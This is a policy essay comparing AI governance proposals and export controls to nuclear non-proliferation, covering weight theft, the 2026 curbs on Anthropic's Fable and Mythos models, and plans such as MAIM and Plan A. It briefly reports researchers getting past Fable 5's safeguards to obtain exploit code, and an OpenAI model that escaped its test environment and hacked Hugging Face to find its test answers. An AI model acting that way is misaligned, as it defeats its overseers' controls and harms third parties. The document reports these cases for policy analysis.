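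Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is hard to control with export rules because a rule on weights does not cover those answers. Companies sell them to millions of customers. A company can close an account once it notices a suspicious pattern of use, but the customer keeps the answers already collected.

### Theft of weights

There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that does notice may prefer not to announce it. In one well-known leak, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

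The security needed to protect a model's weights depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation study by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. It concluded that AI companies could not yet withstand the most capable states and would need help from national security agencies to do so. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It designed the controls mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states.

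A thief who steals a model gets the weights themselves, whereas distillation produces an imperfect imitation. Open-weight releases reduce the value of theft, since the thief then gains only the closed model's lead of a few months. Theft would matter most for models that developers consider too dangerous to publish.

### People and published methods

Know-how spreads even when a model's files are secure. Hatz's review cites a study in which the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that rivals of a secret AI project would stay close behind even if it were as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving little time for safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can also damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

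Some transfers of know-how are criminal. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Most transfers are legal, as when a researcher takes years of experience to a new employer. China also depends less on such transfers than is often assumed. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston traced about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had been at an American institution at some point.

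DeepSeek's R1 shows how briefly a training method can stay secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method to itself. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release. DeepSeek also published a description of its training method, so other developers could use it without rediscovering it. Cloutier and colleagues see a recurring cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance and rivals identify and replicate it.

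Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether talent and distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. It estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with so little compute can run fewer experiments, so they have more reason to learn from other companies' results.

### The 2025 control on model weights

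The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights through export classification 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It did not apply to published weights or to closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so its scope would have narrowed as open-weight models improved.

The exclusion of published weights was in line with American export law, which generally does not control published technology. It also meant that a company needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone in the world to use. Officials could defend this in early 2025, when the strongest models were closed and officials thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

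Epoch AI's estimates show that training compute was also a poor guide to which models were most capable. The organization's capability scores combine the results of many tests.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |

Only xAI's Grok 4 would have crossed the threshold. The three models' scores are too close to rank them confidently, and Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. But Kimi K2.5, released about six months after Grok 4, apparently reached a similar level with less than an eightieth of Grok 4's training operations. A threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also have covered GPT-4, released in 2023.

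The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before its export control on model weights, 4E091, was seriously tested. Morrison Foerster notes that the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the control.

### The curbs on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict access to particular AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export control to target specific AI models.

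The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company could also breach such an order if its software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

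A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the official letter gave no details. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

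Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already download.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that, while officials in Washington were still debating what to do about Fable, users were praising GLM-5.2 as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable.

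The settlement resembled a supplier's agreement with one company more than a rule. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interferes more often with harmless programming work. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

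The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who launched Pax Silica, said the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe. The government showed that it could stop the use of a closed model within hours, which no government can do with published weights. But foreign customers also learned that they could lose an American model overnight, and a downloaded Chinese model does not carry that risk.

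### Do open weights defeat a supplier group?

The nuclear suppliers spent decades recruiting rival sellers into their group. When an AI developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them for free, so one such developer outside a similar group for AI is enough to supply everyone.

An AI Frontiers article argues that if open-weight models that trail the leading models by a few months are good enough for most business, crime and military work, states have less reason to stockpile export-controlled chips. A supplier group would then be protecting a lead that few buyers need. The article argues that a few months' lead matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons because AI becomes useful by degrees, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

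Defenders of chip controls reply that a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a single copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes

2,800 / 80 = 35 chips

and serving many users takes far more. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it handled 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 H800s. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At DeepSeek's efficiency, that would take roughly 94,000 H800s. Newer chips and smaller models would reduce the number, but a country that wants AI throughout its economy or armed forces still needs a great many chips.

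The reply is much weaker for misuse, which may need only one copy of a model. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though neither model completed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. No supplier group could stop everyone who might misuse a model from getting 35 chips, and the American limit on remote access allows twenty times that number.

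Chips matter most for training the next generation of models. A country that only downloads models depends on others to train and publish the next one. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about 23 days, but would need more than five years to repeat Grok 4's. The two models scored about the same, so a developer that follows closely may need far fewer chips than the leader did.

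Open weights therefore prevent a group from controlling who has a model of a given ability, unless the group includes every developer able to train and publish a dangerous model. Several of the most important of these developers are in China. A group could still limit how widely a rival can use AI or how soon it can train something better.

### Open release and dangerous capabilities

One argument for open release is that it gives users control over their tools. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices too. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60 per cent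 as much.

The spread of trained models gives poorer states and small communities tools that the market might never sell them. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model along with its data and training code. These cases resemble the peaceful uses of nuclear technology that the NPT promises its members, except that nobody had to ask for access.

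None of these examples requires a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, so a limit based on dangerous capabilities could still allow them. Developers could publish most models and withhold the few that tests showed to be dangerous, at least until defenders had time to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the safety organisation SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks and no biology tasks with possible weapons uses. SaferAI favours limits on dangerous models, while Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, defends openness.

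The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports gives defenders a short time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This helps more with software, which companies can repair quickly if they try, than with biology, where new vaccines and protective equipment can take years. A capability limit would also need reliable tests, and someone who modifies a model after its release may bring out abilities that the tests missed.

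American officials considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban that only American developers obeyed would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo that December, while leaving the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to anyone.

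## Proposed AI regimes built on these models

Since 2023, AI companies, scholars and forecasters have drafted regimes for advanced AI that borrow openly from nuclear history. Most would limit the training of very powerful models on very large numbers of chips. They differ more over what states would get for joining and what would happen to those that cheated.

### Inspectors and a pause button

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a proposal for an "IAEA for AI". *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a system.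 Companies would adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits.

The founders offer states nothing for joining except safety, and they name no penalty. The IAEA cannot punish a state either, but it can report one to the Security Council, whereas the new authority would have nobody to report to. The founders thought that preventing superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and they did not want the authority to do it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later held up the IAEA as a model too. According to AI Frontiers, he was answering an interviewer who asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

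*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could stop dangerous training by controlling the chips it needs. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily halt all training above a set amount of computation. Chips would enforce part of the limit themselves, for example by counting their operations or shutting down when a licence expired. A global registry would track chips and their buyers, and national laws would restrict exports and production. Some of these measures would prevent breaches, but if one occurred, regulators could fine the data centre or seize its chips. Nobody makes the self-limiting chips yet, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on the registry, the laws and ordinary inspection.

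Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two limits from existing proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips. The limit for a cluster corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. If training achieved 30 per cent of that speed, such a cluster would use up the limit for a training run in

10²⁵ / (0.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 333,000 seconds, or just under four days

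A much smaller cluster could break the training limit of 10²⁵ operations within weeks, so inspectors could not rely on the size of a site alone. By Epoch AI's estimates, the limit would also have allowed Kimi K2.5 and forbidden GPT-5, although the two scored about the same.

An expert panel would revise the limit regularly to keep up with better training methods. It could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given test score with less computation than the previous best. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not want to use such tests as the main trigger, because nobody can test for an unforeseen danger. Their method would keep the limit current, but a government would have to sign without knowing how much training it would be allowed in five years.

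### Clubs, caps and monopolies

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a regime that relies on exclusion. Hatz summarises it as three commitments: members would regulate the development of the most capable AI at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together restrict non-members' access to essential inputs, above all chips. The chip controls and Pax Silica already provide parts of this regime. But the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement favour light regulation, which is in tension with the first commitment, so a state could belong to the present coalition without restricting what AI its companies train.

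In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) sort the options by who governs a technology and at what stage. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find that only one multilateral arrangement, which they call "NPT+", has a strong precedent. Under it, states that have the technology stop it from spreading and agree on norms for its use. This leaves the leading powers free to keep developing the technology, which is a serious gap if the danger comes from an accident during development. NPT+ would also have to deal with models that anyone can copy.

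Limits on development would close the gap. States or an international body could enforce them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, for example, it still had nuclear ones. They also note that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. Inspection is especially difficult for AI that helps with hacking. A cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw that the target does not know about, so showing it to an inspector may ruin it, whereas explosives can be counted without weakening them.

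Emery-Xu and colleagues return to an idea from the 1940s, an international monopoly. A single organisation would control the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Monitoring could be less invasive because nobody else would be allowed to run a large project, so inspectors would only have to find one, not work out what it was for. Countries would lose sovereignty, however, and their governments would have to agree on who ran the organisation. In 1946 they could not agree on the order of disarmament.

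In the fourth possibility, one actor gets so far ahead that it dominates the others without their consent. The United States could have done this when it alone had nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever leads in AI. They do not choose among the four possibilities because they think it is too soon to know which is feasible.

### Sabotage as a penalty

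None of these schemes sets out how to punish a great power that breaks the rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. MAIM requires no treaty, and each state would rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the others.

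MAIM requires more from intelligence services than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can wait until an attack has happened and still retaliate. A government trying to stop a superintelligence project would have to recognise it and strike before it succeeded, when the evidence was weakest. Deterrence theory can also support the opposite policy, protecting data centres instead of threatening them as MAIM does. Hatz's review describes work by Baum and colleagues in which AI powers coexist fairly peacefully because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

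The strategy's non-proliferation part is closer to the NPT. The United States and China would remain rivals, but both would try to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hatz lists three ways to do this: tracking chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards against misuse into the models. Open-weight releases limit what protecting weights can achieve.

### Plan A

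The most detailed scheme is Plan A, which *AI 2040* presented in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and is written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep advancing slowly and publish everything about their research except the model weights.

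*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would establish control:

1. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories.
2. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power that large data centres use.
3. They would move the chips to data centres open to the other side's auditors, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to prepare.

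Each government would regulate its own companies. Together they would set a ceiling on the capability of models and gradually raise it. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on making more powerful ones safe. Other countries would later join a "Consortium". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

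The two founders would also make concessions to each other. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the United States would give up its lead in training methods, because Chinese developers could read American research. In exchange, it would keep a lead in computing power.

The penalty is the most unusual part. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, as in Gan's model, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be faster than the one before it. Kokotajlo's team therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Alternatively, American data centres could be built in Mongolia and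 Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the rival could seize them, which would also eliminate the computing power.

The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But 1.5 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone equals about 345,000 H100s. That is more than four times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and a state could train large models on it. The estimate of a decade also depends on the assumption that a secret project could not use such models to speed up its research much.

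Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette but defends it as better than any alternative he knows.

### What Plan A leaves to bargaining

In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, objects that agreements normally exist to settle such disputes by other means. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Plan A specifies how each side could destroy the other's data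 centres but has no procedure for resolving a disagreement before it reaches that point.

A member of the project replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present and invited the critic to suggest a better structure. That answers the charge that the plan would make matters worse, but it doesn't explain why a government would expose a growing part of its economy to a rival without knowing the rules. Those rules would be hard to settle because neither of the two dominant members would want a third party to hold the deciding vote. The IAEA's board can find against a state by majority vote, as it did with Iran, but no majority has ever had that kind of power over the United States or China.

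The same critic raises a problem that also affects MAIM. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has them. With a dangerous AI project, the warning would probably come from experts who disagreed about what the project could do. Governments might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to such a project. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's could gain from a breakdown in which both sides lost their chips.

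Destroying chips would not destroy knowledge either. Under Plan A, companies publish new training methods and the Consortium forbids the dangerous ones. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a state leaving the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. By then more companies and countries would also have the means to race. Plan A deliberately lets competitors catch up, but Hatz's review includes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

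Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. His example is a rule requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He argues that it would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn so much from American ones.

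He also sees a problem with badly enforced export controls. If smugglers have scattered chips around China, the Chinese government may not know where they are, and so could not prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | What members get | Who checks | What violators face |
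|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | Projects above a threshold | Safety | An international authority | No penalty named |
| Chips for Peace | Risky development, through national law | A share of AI's benefits | National regulators | Outsiders lose chips and other inputs |
| NPT+ | Spread to new states, and some uses | Stability | States | Pressure from other states |
| International monopoly | Advanced AI outside one organisation | A share in its control | The organisation | Whatever its founders agree |
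| Superintelligence Strategy | Bids for dominance, and access for rogue actors | No membership, but protection from a dominant rival | Each state's intelligence services | Sabotage |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a compute limit | Protection from dangerous models | Auditors, with a chip registry | Fines and seizure of chips |
| Plan A | Very fast AI research, and models above a shared ceiling | Open research, access to AI, a share of the wealth | The other side's auditors | Destruction of new data centres |

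The schemes that try to restrain the great powers themselves have harsher penalties. Fines are enough to stop a company when its own government wants it stopped, but they do little to deter a government that is behind the violation.

### No agreed line between uses

Some objections would remain even if inspectors could follow every chip. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers argues that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, so a regime that treats it like a weapon interferes with all of them. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) makes a similar point about products that companies design for mass use.

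Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of how close the good and bad uses of AI can be. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. An inspector visiting a week earlier would have seen no sign of this, only a drug company with ordinary computers.

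Most of the proposals limit the power of a model or the scale of its training, whatever the developer's purpose. Such a limit is easier to state, but it makes countries give up more. A country without nuclear weapons can still have reactors and cancer clinics, but one that gives up models above a certain level also gives up whatever medicines and inventions those models would have produced. Plan A tries to compensate by setting its long pause at a level high enough, by its forecast, to make everyone rich, with economies growing several times faster than any has before. If that forecast is wrong, members will give up much more than they get.

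In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson reply that critics exaggerate how narrow nuclear governance is. The IAEA also works on medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and it inspects private installations as well as public ones. This shows that one agency can deal with many uses, but it does not settle the harder problem, because a hospital does not need bomb material, while a drug company may well want the most capable model available.

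AI Frontiers also argues that more physics PhDs would make it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison is weak because each physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help a terrorist, whereas people can remove a published model's safeguards and run thousands of copies of it.

### Value that rises by degrees

The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI becomes useful gradually, like electricity or the combustion engine, unlike a first nuclear bomb. If so, limits on AI would also be harder to enforce, because no single violation would be obvious to everyone. A government that trained a model slightly above the limit would gain a slight advantage, and its rivals would hesitate to bomb a data centre over it. Repeated small violations could make the limit meaningless.

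The contrast is less sharp than the essay makes it. Iran has gained bargaining power, and suffered two wars, over uranium it has not made into a bomb. Gradual gains can also help a governance regime, since a small breach does limited harm and leaves time to respond.

AI Frontiers accepts one large exception, which is that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give whoever made it a lasting advantage, although the essay calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. Kokotajlo expects such a breakthrough and thinks a six-month lead could be enough. Much of the disagreement over nuclear models is about this forecast. A regime with the power to destroy data centres is out of proportion to the danger if AI keeps improving gradually. But if AI systems can sharply speed up AI research, the last months before superintelligence could matter as much as the last months before a first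 nuclear bomb.

The two governments may not share the forecast. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that they will want a deal only if they begin to fear loss of control or realise they are not catching up. The critic of Plan A doubts they will. China leads in electricity generation, batteries, robots and much else, and the critic puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months.

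### Private developers

Unlike the first nuclear weapons, which governments built, the most capable AI is built by companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a warning from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests. Kissinger and Allison add that AI advances so quickly that it may have changed before diplomats finish negotiating.

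Governments have power over the private companies that develop AI because chips and data centres sit on some government's territory. The American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models offline within hours. Export controls and safeguards have always had to deal with companies too, including Toshiba Machine and the operators of civilian reactors. Expertise is a more serious difficulty, because the IAEA's inspectors know as much about a reactor as its operators do, but few officials can judge a leading AI company's training methods, and most people with that ability work for the companies. It is also awkward that OpenAI wrote one of the best-known outlines of an "IAEA for AI", since the agency would have to inspect OpenAI.

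A government that took the danger of AI seriously might not leave companies in charge of developing it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that American politicians would rather nationalise the laboratories than negotiate with China while the laboratories were privately owned. If both countries nationalised their laboratories, a treaty would need to bind fewer parties, but each government might be reluctant to open its own programme to inspectors.

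### Alarm without a Hiroshima

Afina and Lewis argue that the IAEA and the NPT grew out of a deep fear of nuclear war, which the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made real. In June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable risk from AI. They worried that talk of extinction was distracting from harms already happening, particularly to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

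There is more evidence now, though still no catastrophe. 80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo is also encouraged by how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing AI licensing to restricting Anthropic's models.

His war games are less encouraging. In many of the roughly one hundred his team has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent system had gone rogue. The participants were playing roles, so the games are not a forecast of what presidents would do. They do illustrate the difference from 1945, when the disaster that alarmed everyone left governments time to act.

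Boudreaux and colleagues, in the RAND study that Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Fear on one side would not be enough. Even if an American official who fears losing to China and a Chinese official who fears American control are equally alarmed about AI, they may want opposite things.

Backovsky and Bryson think governments should set up an agency before they agree on a treaty. The IAEA opened in 1957, and by the time the NPT came into force in 1970, it had built up the expertise to carry out the treaty's inspections. They attribute the agency's success to technical ability, legitimacy and independence from its members. It showed that independence in 2003, when its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no revived nuclear weapons programme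 in Iraq, contradicting the American case for war. The invasion went ahead, so independence made the agency credible but did not give it the power to prevent the war. The IAEA also had thirteen years to develop before the NPT, which is a long time for AI. An agency that opened in 2027 and took as long to mature would be ready in 2040, the year superintelligence arrives in Plan A.

### Standards bodies and existing regulators

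The critics would rather adapt institutions that already work. AI Frontiers cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, along with national rules for consumer products, bank loans and weapons tests. Bank regulators would then judge AI that approves loans, and medical regulators would judge AI that reads scans. Afina and Lewis also favor the FDA's approach of staged releases, thorough audits and assessments of indirect effects. Internationally, they would start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gathers evidence for governments, or give the telecommunication union a larger role.

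Existing regulators know their industries and can deal with present harms without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. Newer bodies for AI have a poor record by comparison. Bryson served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in 2020. Its terms of reference ruled out work on high-level norms, policy and national defence, and its organisers told the experts to choose their own projects, with little idea of what the member governments wanted.

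Afina and Lewis suggest that the International Telecommunication Union's approach suits a fast-moving technology because a conference regularly revises its radio rules. But that conference meets only every three or four years, which is too seldom to keep limits on AI up to date as training methods improve.

The main reply to the critics is that such bodies work best when their members already want to comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that national standards are promising for the use of AI but much less so when developers are racing and each gains by cutting corners. Suppose that a developer gains g by ignoring a safety rule, and that a regulator catches it with probability p and makes it lose F. It has a financial reason to comply only if

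p × F ≥ g

For radio frequencies, the gain from breaking the rules, g, is usually negative, because a broadcaster that ignores the plan suffers interference along with everyone else. Little enforcement is therefore necessary. In a race for a technology that might be worth trillions of dollars, g could be enormous. If a developer expected to gain $10 billion by breaking the rules and had a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $50 billion to deter it. No standards body can penalise a government's own secret programme.

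Aviation offers a model for AI because countries that fall short of its standards can be excluded. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if these meet common minimum standards, but may reject those that don't. An airline whose government ignores the standards can lose its foreign routes. Governments could likewise refuse to admit AI models from countries with lax rules. This would matter to companies that sell abroad, but it would not affect a model that a developer kept for its own research or that an army used in secret, since neither would need foreign approval.

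A regulator that acts only when a product goes on sale would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. The FDA must clear a new drug before a company tries it on people, so an AI regulator closely modeled on the FDA would cover testing as well as release. To enforce its rules on testing, its staff would need to know about large training projects before they finished and be able to enter the buildings that housed them. Much of this work is what OpenAI's founders wanted an international inspectorate to do.
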